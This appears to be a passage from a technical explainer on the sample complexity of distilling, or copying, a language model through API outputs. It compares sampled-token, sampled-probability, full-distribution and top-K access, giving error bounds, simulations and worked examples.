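|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.783 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.196 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.022 |

The total variation distance between the teacher and the copier is 0.18, and more data does not reduce it. A temperature of 0.5 also squares and rescales a distribution's probabilities, so the copier learns a sharpened version of the teacher, even though every number the API returned was correct.

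The distortion can be extreme with a large vocabulary. Suppose a teacher gives one token a probability of 0.1 and spreads the rest evenly over 100,000 others. Squaring these probabilities leaves that token with 99.9% of the total, so the student produces it almost every time, and the TV between student and teacher is 0.90.

Zhao and Zhu identify two kinds of teacher for which the bias disappears: those that give all tokens the same probability and those that put all their probability on a single token. The bias from squaring also disappears for a teacher that splits its probability evenly among some tokens and never uses the others, although their theorem leaves this case out. The mistake is easy to overlook because a copier who tries the weighted loss on a teacher that nearly always gives the same answer will see hardly any bias, and may then use the loss on prompts with many reasonable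 answers.

Importance sampling estimates an average under a distribution p using draws from another distribution q, weighting each draw by p/q. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) applies this to distillation. When the tokens come from the teacher's own distribution, p and q are equal and every draw has a weight of one. A student with 300 million parameters trained on such draws reached a language-modelling loss of 2.75, the same as with the teacher's full distribution. This required storing about 12 distinct tokens per position on average. Sampling tokens uniformly across the vocabulary and correcting with weights made training diverge, because the estimates were too noisy.

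Cross-entropy can also reach the fast rate if the copier removes duplicates first. When each distinct token counts once, weighted by its revealed probability, the best student uses the teacher's probabilities for the tokens that have appeared, scaled up to sum to one. Its TV at each prompt equals the missing mass, so the SA/(en) bound applies. But this student gives every unseen token a probability of zero.

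### Matching the log-probabilities

Zhao and Zhu's own solution is to make the student's log-probability equal to the revealed one, by minimizing the squared difference:

½ Σᵢ [log π(aᵢ|sᵢ) − log π\*(aᵢ|sᵢ)]².

This loss adapts one that Ba and Caruana proposed in 2014, which includes all tokens at each prompt instead of just the sampled ones. Each term is zero when the student gives the token in that record the right probability. The student can do this for all records at once, so it makes no difference how often a token appears. In the weighted cross-entropy, by contrast, giving one token more probability leaves less for the others, so repeats change which probabilities minimize the loss.

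A real network may be unable to match every revealed value. Repeats then affect the result, but sensibly, because tokens the teacher samples more often count for more. The average loss per record is ½ Σₐ π\*(a|s)(log π(a|s) − log π\*(a|s))², which is approximately the KL divergence when the student is already close to the teacher. Zhao and Zhu leave a full analysis of such limited students to future work.

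Any division of the remaining probability among the unseen tokens gives a loss of zero, and the TV bound holds for all of them. Zhao and Zhu divide it evenly in their simulations. A pre-trained student could instead keep its own relative probabilities for unseen tokens, such as "floor" and "roof", and adjust only their total. Anshumann and colleagues tested this approach with lists of a teacher's top tokens. They merge all the other tokens into one "ghost token" and train the student to match its probability, which is divided among the individual tokens according to the student's existing relative probabilities. The same method would work for sampled tokens.

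The loss uses log-probabilities, whereas practical versions often use raw logits, and the difference matters. Suppose the student's logits for "mat" and "sofa" equal the teacher's log-probabilities. The logits for "floor" and "roof" are still unconstrained, and if they are too high, the softmax gives "mat" and "sofa" too little probability even though their logits match. If the student's normalized log-probabilities match instead, the total probability of the unseen tokens must also be right.

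KL depends heavily on how the student divides the remaining probability, because it is infinite if the student gives zero to any token the model can produce. A student that has seen the probabilities of "mat" and "sofa" and puts the remaining 0.119 on "roof" has a TV of 0.087 but an infinite KL. If it splits the 0.119 evenly among the unseen tokens, the KL is 0.013. In general, an even split keeps the KL at or below the remaining probability times the logarithm of the number of unseen tokens.

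In the worst case, revealing the probabilities can improve KL by only a constant factor, whereas it improves TV from 1/√n to 1/n. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2025) discusses add-one smoothing, a method dating back to Laplace that adds one to every token's count before the student computes its probabilities. For a single prompt, this keeps the expected KL at or below A/n using sampled tokens alone. With the coin-toss teachers, the expected KL is at least 0.127(A − 1)/(n + 1) even when the API reveals probabilities, because each pair that hasn't appeared adds at least ln 2 times the live token's probability. The worst-case KL therefore falls as A/n with or without the revealed probabilities. For a fixed teacher, they help more, because counting eventually has a KL of around (A − 1)/(2n), while matching the revealed probabilities makes KL fall exponentially.

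### What the simulations test

Zhao and Zhu compared the losses on a teacher that puts half its probability on one token per prompt and spreads the other half evenly over all tokens. They ran two simulations, one with 100 prompts and 25 tokens and one with a single prompt and 100 tokens, and repeated each 100 times at every sample size. The squared formula implies that weighted cross-entropy should level off at a TV of about 0.45 with 25 tokens and 0.49 with 100. Its error did not converge to zero in either simulation, while the errors of counting and log-probability matching did.

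This teacher is unusually favourable to log-probability matching, however. All tokens except the favourite are equally likely, so once the favourite has been sampled, the copier can recover the whole row by splitting the remaining probability evenly. The error therefore falls exponentially. Zhao and Zhu describe the example as very easy to learn.

To check the worst-case rate, they used one of the coin-toss teachers and let its probabilities change with n, as in the proof. The error of log-probability matching had a slope close to −1 on a log-log plot, as the theory predicts. But this example hardly distinguishes the training losses, because for large n the teacher gives almost all its probability to one token. That makes the bias of weighted cross-entropy nearly invisible and lets counting achieve a rate of 1/n too. The evidence that weighted cross-entropy fails comes from the easy teacher.

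### Checking a copy is cheaper than making one

Researchers in distribution testing study how to use the same kind of access to learn some property of an unknown distribution without learning all of it. Onak and Sun (2018), in *Probability–Revealing Samples*, introduced a model in which every sample comes with its probability. They gave algorithms for tasks such as estimating the distance between distributions and the number of possible outcomes. When there are enough outcomes, these algorithms use the optimal number of samples, up to a constant factor.

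For a copier, the most useful of these tasks is measuring how close the student already is to the teacher. The copier draws fresh records from the teacher and computes 1 − π̂(a|s)/π\*(a|s) for each, replacing negative values with zero. The average estimates the student's TV from the teacher. Since each value lies between 0 and 1, the precision doesn't depend on the number of prompts or tokens. If the true TV is 0.05, 400 fresh queries measure it with a standard error of about 0.01 or less. The copier can therefore train on a modest number of answers, check the result with few queries, and collect more answers only if necessary. Without the revealed probabilities, the number of samples needed for the check grows with A. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) lists a requirement of order A/log A samples for this kind of distance estimate,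 even for a single distribution.

The copier can also estimate how many tokens matter at a prompt. The expected value of the reciprocal of a sampled token's probability is the number of tokens the teacher can produce. For the cat prompt, the four possible values are about 1.6, 4.2, 11.5 and 31.2, and weighting them by the teacher's probabilities gives exactly 4. Tokens with tiny probabilities make this estimate very unstable, so *Estimating the Effective Support Size in Constant Query Complexity* (Narayanan and Tětek, 2022) instead estimates how many tokens are needed to cover all but a small share of the probability. The method uses only the probabilities of sampled tokens, and the number of samples doesn't depend on the vocabulary size.

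That count predicts how many draws a copier needs much better than the vocabulary size does. Suppose 20 tokens cover 99% of the probability at a prompt. The expected missing mass after n draws is then at most 0.01 + 20/(en), and this bound falls to 0.05 after about 184 draws. For Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the worst-case bound A/(en) doesn't fall to 0.05 until about 1.1 million draws of the same prompt.

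Real APIs don't return exact probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks and found that the log-probability of a given token fluctuated around an average. Other customers' requests in the same batch can affect the result, and successive requests may run on different hardware. If every revealed probability is off by at most 1%, the error adds at most 0.01 to the student's TV, and averaging repeated answers should reduce it further. But the copier can no longer compute a very small missing mass by subtraction, because the noise is much larger than that mass.

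The values are still precise enough to be very informative. Chauvin and colleagues could detect changes to a model as small as a single step of fine-tuning by comparing average log-probabilities for one output token. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for a method that compares the generated text. They found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log-probabilities. These endpoints can return 5 to 20 values per position, which means that many real interfaces provide a top-K list as well as the probability of the sampled token.

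### Choosing which token to score

With sampled-probability access, the copier learns a token's probability only when that token is sampled. An API that scores any token on request removes this limit. Canonne and Rubinfeld call the combination of random samples and such requests dual access. Onak and Sun place their own access model strictly between dual access and plain samples. Dual access helps when someone wants to compare two unknown models, because they can sample a token from one and request the other's probability for it. With sampled-probability access, they have to wait until the other model produces the same token.

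With dual access, a copier that can list the prompts can request all SA entries in the teacher's table of probabilities and recover the teacher exactly, instead of estimating it from samples. The running example needs 50,000 requests, or 49,000 if the copier calculates the last entry of each row by subtraction. Both are fewer than the 88,000 queries that the hardest teachers require for an average TV of 0.05 with sampled-probability access.

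A copier who can't choose the token may gain some of the same benefit by raising the temperature. Chauvin and colleagues define log-probabilities as those at temperature 1. If an API reports these values whatever temperature it samples at, a higher temperature makes rare tokens appear more often without changing their reported values. In the extreme case of uniform draws from 50 tokens, about 150 draws of a prompt reduce the expected missing mass to 0.05, whatever the teacher's distribution. Sampling at temperature 1 can take up to 368 draws. The lower bound of order SA/n doesn't cover this strategy, because it assumes that the tokens come from the distribution the student has to match.

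When one organization controls both the teacher and the student, some current distillation methods use its access to both. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) describes one in which the student writes the text by sampling a token at each position, and the teacher returns its log-probability for that token. The training signal is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so here the revealed number affects the gradient. This signal gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. The estimate is noisy, and according to the paper, the method can make the student's answers less varied. An outside copier can use this method only if the API scores text that the copier supplies, not just text the API generated.

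## Add the full distribution and compare the three levels

When the API returns a prompt's whole row of probabilities, the copier has nothing left to estimate about that prompt. One answer to "The cat sat on the" gives it all four probabilities. All the remaining error comes from prompts the copier never saw. Zhao and Zhu proved that the smallest achievable worst-case error then falls as S/n, regardless of the number of tokens. Setting S/n to 0.05 in the running example gives 20,000 queries, compared with 1 million when the API reveals only the sampled token's probability.

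### Only unseen prompts cost anything

The upper bound is the missing-mass calculation again, applied to prompts instead of tokens. The student is exact at every prompt in the data, and its TV at any other prompt is at most 1, so

E[TV(π̂, π\* | ρ)] ≤ Σₛ ρ(s)(1 − ρ(s))ⁿ ≤ S/(en).

For the running example this comes to about 7,400 queries. Zhao and Zhu's version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ adds 3√S ln(1/δ)/n to the error, so a copier who wants to be 99% sure of meeting the target needs about 16,000 queries.

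The choice of training loss hardly matters here, although it mattered a lot for sampled probabilities. Ordinary distillation minimizes the cross-entropy between the teacher's full list and the student's, which is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence. The KL divergences over the data sum to zero only if the student matches the teacher at every prompt it has seen. All minimizers therefore agree on those prompts and can differ only on the rest, and the S/(en) bound applies to all of them. Reversing the KL divergence or matching log-probabilities gives the same rows.

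This equivalence depends on the student being a table that can hold any row. A network too small to match every row has to compromise, and different losses lead to different compromises. Zhao and Zhu suspect this could explain why matching logits sometimes works better than cross-entropy in practice.

Full distributions also help when the score is KL instead of TV. Revealing the sampled token's probability improved the worst-case KL only by a constant factor. With full distributions, the student can give every token the same probability at prompts it hasn't seen, which keeps the KL there at or below ln A. The expected KL is then at most S ln A/(en), which grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens A. In the running example, about 29,000 queries are enough to bring the expected KL down to 0.05.

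### Rare prompts set the limit

For the lower bound, Zhao and Zhu give S − 1 rare prompts probability 1/(n + 1) each and assign the remaining probability to one common prompt. The teacher answers each prompt with a fixed token, chosen at random from all A tokens. Zhao and Zhu took the prompt probabilities from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which studies learners that copy an expert's decisions.

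Each rare prompt has a chance of at least 1/e of never appearing in n draws. If it doesn't appear, the records contain no information about its answer, because the teacher's answers to different prompts are unrelated. Zhao and Zhu show that the student's expected TV at such a prompt is at least ½, which gives a lower bound of

(S − 1)/(2e(n + 1)).

The exact value is 1 − 1/A, whatever probabilities the student picks. Using it almost doubles the lower bound for 50 tokens. The running example then requires at least 7,200 queries in the worst case, and the upper bound shows that about 7,360 are enough. The constant is therefore practically settled for full-distribution access, but not for the other two levels.

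The teacher in this construction is deterministic, so one sampled token reveals the whole row, and the S/n limit applies at every access level. A seller whose model always gives the same answer to the same prompt therefore reveals nothing extra by publishing the probabilities.

As with the earlier lower bounds, the hard case changes with n. At 7,200 queries, it has one prompt accounting for 86% of the traffic and the other 999 sharing the rest. If all prompts are equally common instead, the expected share of unseen prompts is (1 − 1/S)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−n/S). This falls to 0.05 after S ln 20 draws, about 3,000 in the running example. The true worst case takes about 2.5 times as many, while setting the constant to one gives 20,000. The gap between equally common prompts and the worst case widens for a more accurate copy. A target of 0.001 takes about 6,900 queries with equally common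 prompts and 368,000 with the least favourable frequencies.

Zhao and Zhu simulated both situations. The full-distribution student's error fell at a rate close to 1/n with the rare prompts and exponentially with equally common prompts.

### Choosing the prompts

A copier who can list the prompts can send each one once instead of waiting for it to come up. With full-distribution access, this recovers the whole table, so 1,000 queries give a perfect copy in the running example.

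Some copiers can influence the mix of prompts without controlling each one. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, works out the best mix for a learner that draws situations at random and masters each one the first time it appears. His example has four situations that come up in use with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With five draws, the best mix leaves out the rarest situation and covers 84.2% of use on average. Drawing each situation as often as it comes up in use covers 82.9%, and drawing them equally often covers 76.3%. With 20 draws, drawing them equally often covers 99.7%, while matching their frequency in use covers 97.6%. A copier who could pick each prompt would cover everything with four queries.

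Choosing prompts helps much less when the API returns only sampled tokens. The paired teachers from the earlier lower bound have equally common prompts, and the answers at one prompt give no information about the hidden signs at another. Drawing one prompt more often leaves fewer draws for the others, and because the error at a prompt falls only with the square root of its draws, an uneven split adds more error at the neglected prompts than it removes at the favored ones. Zhao and Zhu's proof depends only on the average number of draws per prompt, so it extends to this case with the same constant, even if the copier picks each prompt after seeing all the earlier answers.

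The copier can still save some queries if some rows are harder to estimate than others. *Adaptive Sampling for Estimating Multiple Probability Distributions* (2019) studies how to divide a sampling budget among several unknown distributions, and its benchmark is an allocation based on full knowledge of them. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 prompts have 50 equally likely tokens and the other 900 have two. With a large budget, the best split then needs about 21% fewer queries than an even split. This saving is useful but small compared with the effect of the access level.

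For sampled-probability access, a short argument shows that choosing can't change the order either. Take the coin-toss teachers and halve the probability of each live token to S/(2(n + 1)). There are (A − 1)/2 pairs at each prompt, so a query to any prompt reveals a new pair with probability at most S(A − 1)/(4(n + 1)). After n queries, the copier has on average found no more than half of the S(A − 1)/2 pairs, however it chose its prompts. Each missing pair costs an expected TV of at least half its live token's probability, with a weight of 1/S. The average error is therefore at least

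S(A − 1)/(16(n + 1)).

In the running example, a copier who chooses every prompt still needs about 60,000 queries for the hardest teachers, while one who draws prompts at random needs at least 88,000.

The saving at the full-distribution level depends on the copier being able to send any prompt it chooses. In imitation learning this is often impossible, because the learner has to reach a situation before it can see what the expert would do there. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds even for learners that can query the expert while interacting with the environment. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves another for deterministic experts, counting only the episodes in which the learner queries the expert. A chat API can create the same obstacle if it lets customers write the question but not the beginning of the answer. The copier then sees what follows a particular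 beginning only when the teacher happens to generate that beginning.

### The three levels side by side

| Access level | Worst-case error | Queries for error ε | Example, constant set to one | Example, best constants | Example, chosen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled-token | √(SA/n) | SA/ε² | 20 million | about 3.1 million | same order |
| Sampled-probability | SA/n | SA/ε | 1 million | 88,000 to 368,000 | at least 60,000 |
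| Full-distribution | S/n | S/ε | 20,000 | 7,200 to 7,400 | 1,000 |

Adding the sampled token's probability reduces the number of outputs the copier needs by a factor of 1/ε, which is 20 in the example. Returning the other 49 probabilities reduces it by a further factor of A, which is 50. Doubling the number of possible tokens doubles the number of outputs needed when the copier sees only sampled tokens, with or without their probabilities, but makes no difference when it sees full distributions.

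The rest of the distribution helps the copier more than the sampled probability does only when A is larger than 1/ε. With Qwen3's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and a target of ε = 0.05, the sampled probability saves a factor of 20 in the worst case and the rest of the distribution saves a factor of 152,000. The sampled probability matters most to a copier who wants a very accurate copy of a model with few possible outputs, such as a classifier with ten classes.

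The full distribution reduces the number of queries a copier needs, but not the number of probabilities it has to collect. At the upper bounds, 7,358 rows of 50 probabilities contain about 368,000 probabilities, the same number that sampled-probability access requires. The amount a seller discloses per query therefore affects the copier's bill mainly if the seller charges by the query or by the token of text, rather than by the number of probabilities returned.

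### Too few queries for the rates to apply

The formulas in the table become informative only when n exceeds SA, which is 50,000 in the running example, or a fraction of SA with better constants. With 10,000 queries, SA/n is 5 and √(SA/n) is about 2.2. Both are above 1, the largest possible TV, so neither limits the error. The larger value of SA/n doesn't mean that revealing the probabilities makes copying harder, since a copier can always ignore them.

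The lower bounds for sampled tokens and sampled probabilities also hold only when n exceeds a fraction of SA, while the bound for full distributions holds once n exceeds S − 1.

The thresholds are very large for a language model. With 1,000 prompts and Qwen3's vocabulary, SA is about 152 million. A copier with 10 million answers would be far below that but might already have a good copy. If about 20 tokens cover nearly all the probability at each prompt, a more realistic threshold is 20S, or 20,000 queries.

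The full distribution can still help in this range. Zhao and Zhu ran one simulation with many tokens and too few samples for their lower bounds to be informative. The full-distribution student still had a smaller error than the student that matched the log-probabilities of sampled tokens.

### Counting a whole response as one label

Treating a whole response as one label, instead of each token, makes almost no difference to the sampled-token and sampled-probability rates. If there are 1,000 questions, a vocabulary of 50 tokens and three tokens in every response, each question has 50³ = 125,000 possible responses, so SA is 125 million. If each token is a label, every partial response counts as a separate prompt, so each question produces 1 + 50 + 2,500 = 2,551 prompts. SA is then 2,551,000 × 50, or about 128 million.

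For full distributions, S is 2.55 million when each token is a label and only 1,000 when each response is a label. But the smaller count assumes that a single query returns the probabilities of all 125,000 responses. An API that returns every token's probability at each step of a response provides three rows of 50 numbers, which don't cover the continuations of responses the teacher didn't write. A copier using such an API has to count token by token. With sampled-probability access, a copier can count by response, because multiplying the probabilities of the sampled tokens gives the probability of the whole response.

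Matching whole responses also requires a smaller error per token. The TV between two distributions over whole responses is at most the sum of the average TVs at each position, and small errors can add up. To guarantee a TV of at most 0.05 over 200-token responses, the copier needs an average TV of at most 0.00025 per token. Making ε 200 times smaller multiplies the required number of token records by 40,000 with sampled tokens, but only by 200 with sampled probabilities or full distributions. Each response supplies 200 of these records, although they aren't independent.

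### A teacher with a heavy tail

The table describes the hardest teacher at each level, and the comparison can be quite different for a particular teacher. Suppose that at a single prompt, the teacher's i-th most likely token has probability pᵢ = c·i^(−α), where α is above 1, the number of tokens is unlimited, and c makes the probabilities sum to one. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow such a power law, with α close to 1, though the distribution after a particular prompt may not. The calculation below covers two estimators, counting and log-probability matching. It isn't a minimax theorem, and other estimators may do better.

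For log-probability matching, the error is at most the missing mass. After n draws, the copier has probably seen the tokens with probabilities well above 1/n, which are those up to rank (cn)^(1/α) or so. The tokens beyond rank K have a total probability of order K^(1−α). Substituting the rank gives a missing mass of order n^(1/α − 1). Novikov derives the constant as well:

missing mass ≈ (c^(1/α)/α) · Γ(1 − 1/α) · n^(1/α − 1),

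where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, found the same exponent while trying to explain why the errors of large neural networks fall as power laws in the amount of data.

For counting, *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* quotes a bound that Berend and Kontorovich proved in 2013. The expected TV is at most Λₙ and at least Λₙ/4 − 1/(4√n), where

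Λₙ = Σ pᵢ (over tokens with pᵢ < 1/n) + (1/(2√n)) Σ √pᵢ (over tokens with pᵢ ≥ 1/n).

The sum over rare tokens is again of order n^(1/α − 1). In the sum over common tokens, √pᵢ is proportional to i^(−α/2). If α is below 2, this sum keeps growing as more tokens cross the 1/n threshold. After division by √n, it also has order n^(1/α − 1), so counting and log-probability matching have the same rate. If α is above 2, the sum converges, so counting has an error of order n^(−1/2), while log-probability matching has a smaller error, of order n^(1/α − 1). At α = 2, counting is worse only by a factor of ln n.

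The table below gives the expected errors, computed numerically, for α = 1.5 and α = 3. The log-probability matching columns show the missing mass, which is the error if the student's guesses about unseen tokens are useless.

| Draws | Counting, α = 1.5 | Matching, α = 1.5 | Counting, α = 3 | Matching, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.0188 | 0.0042 |
| 10,000 | 0.069 | 0.044 | 0.0064 | 0.00091 |
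| 100,000 | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.0021 | 0.00020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.0094 | 0.00069 | 0.000042 |

For α = 1.5, the predicted exponent is −1/3 for both estimators. The missing mass follows it almost exactly, and counting has a slope of −0.32 over the last tenfold increase in draws. The ratio between the two errors rises slowly from 1.5 towards a limit of about 1.8. For α = 3, the ratio keeps growing, from about 4 at 1,000 draws to 16 at a million. Hutter tested the missing mass for α = 2 and α = 1.1, and the fitted exponents were close to the predicted −1/2 and −1/11.

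For α = 1.5, reaching a TV of 0.05 takes about 28,000 draws by counting and 6,700 by matching log-probabilities. Revealing the probabilities cuts the number of draws at this prompt by a factor of about 4, compared with 20 under the worst-case rates. The factor never exceeds about 5.8, even for a much smaller target. Revealed probabilities remove the noise from tokens the copier has seen, but with a tail this heavy, much of the error comes from tokens it has seen rarely or never. One query with the full distribution removes all the error at this prompt.

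A student could beat both estimators if it were given the tokens' ranking by probability and the fact that the probabilities follow a power law. It would then only have to estimate α, and could fill in the tail without seeing it. Real vocabularies are also finite, so the power law in n eventually gives way to faster decay, with the counting error falling as 1/√n and the missing mass falling exponentially. That would take a very large number of draws here, because with α = 1.5 and Qwen3's vocabulary, the rarest token has a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ and would appear about once in 150 million draws.

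The same formula applies to prompts when the API returns full distributions. If prompt frequencies follow a power law with α = 1.5, the copier needs about 6,700 random queries before unseen prompts account for less than 5% of use, even if the list of prompts is infinite and S/n gives no bound.

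## Handle interfaces that show only the K most likely tokens

Many APIs return a short list of the most likely tokens with their probabilities, rather than a single probability or the probabilities of all tokens. A top-2 list for "The cat sat on the" has "mat" with 0.644 and "sofa" with 0.237. It leaves out "floor" and "roof", which share the remaining 0.119, and sending the prompt again returns the same list. Zhao and Zhu's three access levels don't cover this case. At each of their levels, the error approaches zero as the number of queries grows, but with top-K access some error always remains.

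A top-K list still reveals more than sampling at first. At the cat prompt, one top-2 answer leaves 0.119 of the probability unseen, while one sampled token with its probability leaves 0.52 unseen on average. After seven draws, sampling reveals more than the list.

Let h(s) be the probability that the list hides at prompt s. A student that copies the listed probabilities has a TV of at most h(s) at prompts it has seen and at most 1 elsewhere, so

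E[TV(π̂, π\* | ρ)] ≤ S/(en) + Σₛ ρ(s)h(s).

The first term is the bound for full distributions, and the second doesn't depend on n. If the API in the running example returns five tokens that leave out 3% of the probability on average, about 18,400 queries are enough for an average TV of 0.05. If the five tokens leave out 10%, the bound stays above 0.05 however many queries the copier makes.

### All the teachers that fit one answer

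Nie and colleagues study how much a top-K list leaves unknown about the teacher's distribution. They call the set of all teacher distributions compatible with an API's answer the identified set, a term from econometrics. Their main result is for an API that returns raw logits for the K most likely tokens. The copier sees those logits and knows only that the hidden ones are no higher than the lowest of them.

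For the cat prompt, a raw top-2 list shows the logits 3 and 2, so the hidden tokens "floor" and "roof" can each have any logit up to 2. Their combined probability is almost zero if both logits are extremely low, and 0.35 if both are 2. A teacher at either extreme, or anywhere in between, would produce the same list.

The size of the identified set is its TV diameter, the largest TV between any two teachers in it. Nie and colleagues prove that this is exactly

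U_K = (A − K)e^τ / (Z + (A − K)e^τ).

Here A − K is the number of hidden tokens, τ is the lowest logit on the list, and Z is the sum of e^logit over the K listed tokens. (The paper writes V for A and Z_A for Z.) A copier who knows the vocabulary size A can compute U_K from one answer.

The listed logits fix the ratios between the listed tokens' probabilities, so two compatible teachers can differ only in how much probability the hidden tokens have and how that probability is split among them. Each hidden token contributes at most e^τ to the softmax sum. The total hidden probability is therefore largest when all A − K hidden tokens are tied with the last listed one, which gives U_K.

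Now take two compatible teachers with total hidden probabilities t and t′. Their differences on the listed tokens add up to |t − t′|, and those on the hidden tokens to at most t + t′. Half the sum is at most the larger of t and t′, and so at most U_K. A teacher with no hidden probability and one with every hidden token tied at τ are exactly U_K apart. (Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but a teacher can come as close to it as one likes.)

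### Raw scores reveal much less than probabilities

Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and the API returns the two highest raw scores, 5 and 3. Then Z = e⁵ + e³ ≈ 168.5, and the 998 hidden tokens could add at most 998 × e³ ≈ 20,045. Their maximum share of the probability, U_K, is 20,045/20,214, or about 0.99, so the two scores barely narrow down how much probability the two visible tokens have.

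If the API instead returns normalized log-probabilities, the copier can add up the two probabilities. Suppose the total is 0.90. All compatible teachers then give the listed tokens the same probabilities and the hidden tokens a total of 0.10, so no two teachers can be more than 0.10 apart. In general, the diameter is at most the hidden probability, and it equals the hidden probability if two non-overlapping groups of hidden tokens could each hold all of it. No hidden token can be more likely than the last listed one, so each group may need several tokens, but a large vocabulary almost always has enough.

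An API that rescales the K listed probabilities to add up to one reveals as little as one that returns raw scores, because the copier again learns only the ratios between those probabilities. A seller can therefore hide much more by returning a ranked list with relative scores than by returning ordinary log-probabilities, at least at a single prompt.

By the triangle inequality, any student is at least half the diameter from some compatible teacher, but even the best student's worst case can be higher than that. With the raw scores 5 and 3, the best student spreads about 0.84 of its probability evenly over the hidden tokens, and its worst-case TV is also about 0.84. With normalized probabilities, the worst case is almost the full 0.10, because the teacher may have put all of it on one hidden token and the interface doesn't show which.

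### The bound on KL is much looser

Nie and colleagues use the same two extreme teachers to bound the KL divergence from below. Write U for U_K, and let a student give the hidden tokens a total probability r. If the teacher gives them nothing, the KL is −ln(1 − r). If they are all tied at τ, it is at least (1 − U)ln((1 − U)/(1 − r)) + U ln(U/r). The best compromise makes the two equal:

r/(1 − r) = U(1 − U)^((1 − U)/U).

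No student can guarantee a KL below −ln(1 − r) at this value of r. In the 1,000-token example, r is 0.49, so the bound is 0.67.

When U_K is small, this lower bound and the paper's upper bound both approach U_K/e, so the answer is known to first order. The answer is still unknown at realistic values of U_K. For U_K = 0.91, the lower bound is 0.54 and the upper bound in the proof is 1.31.

The paper's lower bound cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, because it is based on only two teachers. Teachers that concentrate their hidden probability on a few tokens can be much harder to copy. Suppose 23 of the 998 hidden tokens, chosen at random, have a logit of 3 and the others have practically no probability. The hidden total is then 0.73, and even a student given this total could do no better on average than to spread it evenly over the hidden tokens. Its KL would be 0.73 × ln(998/23), or about 2.8,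 four times the paper's lower bound. If the interface shows normalized probabilities and the hidden total is 0.10, the worst case is 0.10 × ln 998, or about 0.69.

### How much real lists hide

Nie and colleagues measured U_K on a Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. These are the averages over 3,200 positions:

| K | U_K | Lower bound on KL |
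|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.984 | 0.652 |
| 10 | 0.970 | 0.626 |
| 20 | 0.908 | 0.538 |
| 50 | 0.858 | 0.484 |
| 100 | 0.809 | 0.437 |

Longer lists help little because the vocabulary is large. For U_K to fall to 0.5 at K = 20, the 20 listed tokens together would need to be about 152,000 times as likely as the last one listed. Llama-3.2-1B has a slightly smaller vocabulary but an even higher U_K of 0.942 at K = 20.

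U_K allows for 150,000 hidden tokens, each as likely as the last listed one, which no real language model would produce. The probability actually hidden at K = 20 averages 0.176, which is the relevant number for an API with normalized log-probabilities. It is still more than three times the running example's target of 0.05. Other models and texts give lower values. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B had 0.022 of its probability outside the top 256.

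A copier may also know which public model the teacher started from. Nie and colleagues assume that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than some margin. Each hidden logit is then at most the base model's logit plus the margin, or τ if that is lower. At K = 20, this bound reduces the average diameter from 0.908 to 0.492 for a margin of 1, 0.573 for 2 and 0.752 for 5.

The margin is hard to choose because the copier can check it only on listed tokens. Using the full logits, the researchers found that their own teacher violated even the margin of 5 at 21% of positions. At those positions the true teacher lies outside the smaller set, so the set's diameter gives no guarantee there. The assumption is more reasonable for light fine-tuning than for the heavy fine-tuning they used.

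Even a copier that knew the teacher's output layer couldn't recover the full distribution from one short list. That layer computes all the logits from d internal numbers, where d was between 2,048 and 8,192 in the seven models that Khanbayov and Kurban tested. A rescaled list of K probabilities gives K − 1 linear equations for these d unknowns, so the copier needs K = d + 1 tokens to solve for them. With d = 4,096, a list of 20 tokens leaves 4,077 dimensions undetermined.

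More prompts don't solve the problem by themselves. Nie and colleagues show that if the answers to different prompts are unrelated, the best worst-case KL over many prompts is the average of the values for each prompt. To do better, a copier has to exploit relationships between prompts or get another kind of answer. Hiding the tail doesn't necessarily protect the teacher's abilities either. In their experiments, those abilities passed to the student almost completely through written answers.

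### Why training on top-K lists is biased

The simplest way to train on a top-K list is to treat it as the whole distribution. For the cat prompt, rescaling the listed probabilities to sum to 1 turns 0.644 and 0.237 into 0.731 and 0.269, and the targets for "floor" and "roof" are zero. The student learns to make the top tokens too likely and never to use the others. Anshumann and colleagues show that leaving the listed probabilities unscaled doesn't help, because the loss is still lowest at the rescaled values.

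They also prove that, among all lists of K tokens, the top K give the smallest error at a single position. But these errors always go in the same direction, so averaging over more data doesn't remove them. Randomly sampled tokens are much worse targets individually but are right on average. The gradient of cross-entropy for each logit is the student's probability minus the target, so with sampled tokens the gradient is also right on average.

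Anshumann and colleagues compared the two kinds of target for a student with 300 million parameters. The angle in the table is between each method's gradient and the gradient from the full distribution.

| Teacher's tokens per position | Language-modelling loss | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary text only | 2.81 | |
| Top 12 | 2.87 | 58° |
| Top 50 | 2.80 | 48° |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 30° |
| About 12 sampled | 2.75 | 4° |
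| All | 2.75 | 0° |

With the top 12 tokens, the student did worse than with no teacher at all.

Another common loss also rescales the student's probabilities for the listed tokens, then compares the two rescaled lists. It doesn't push the probabilities of hidden tokens toward zero, but it doesn't constrain their total either. Khanbayov and Kurban give an example with 12 tokens, four of them listed. The hidden tokens have a total probability of 0.20 under the teacher and 0.60 under the student. The loss is still zero because the listed tokens are in the right proportions, even though the KL from teacher to student is 0.335.

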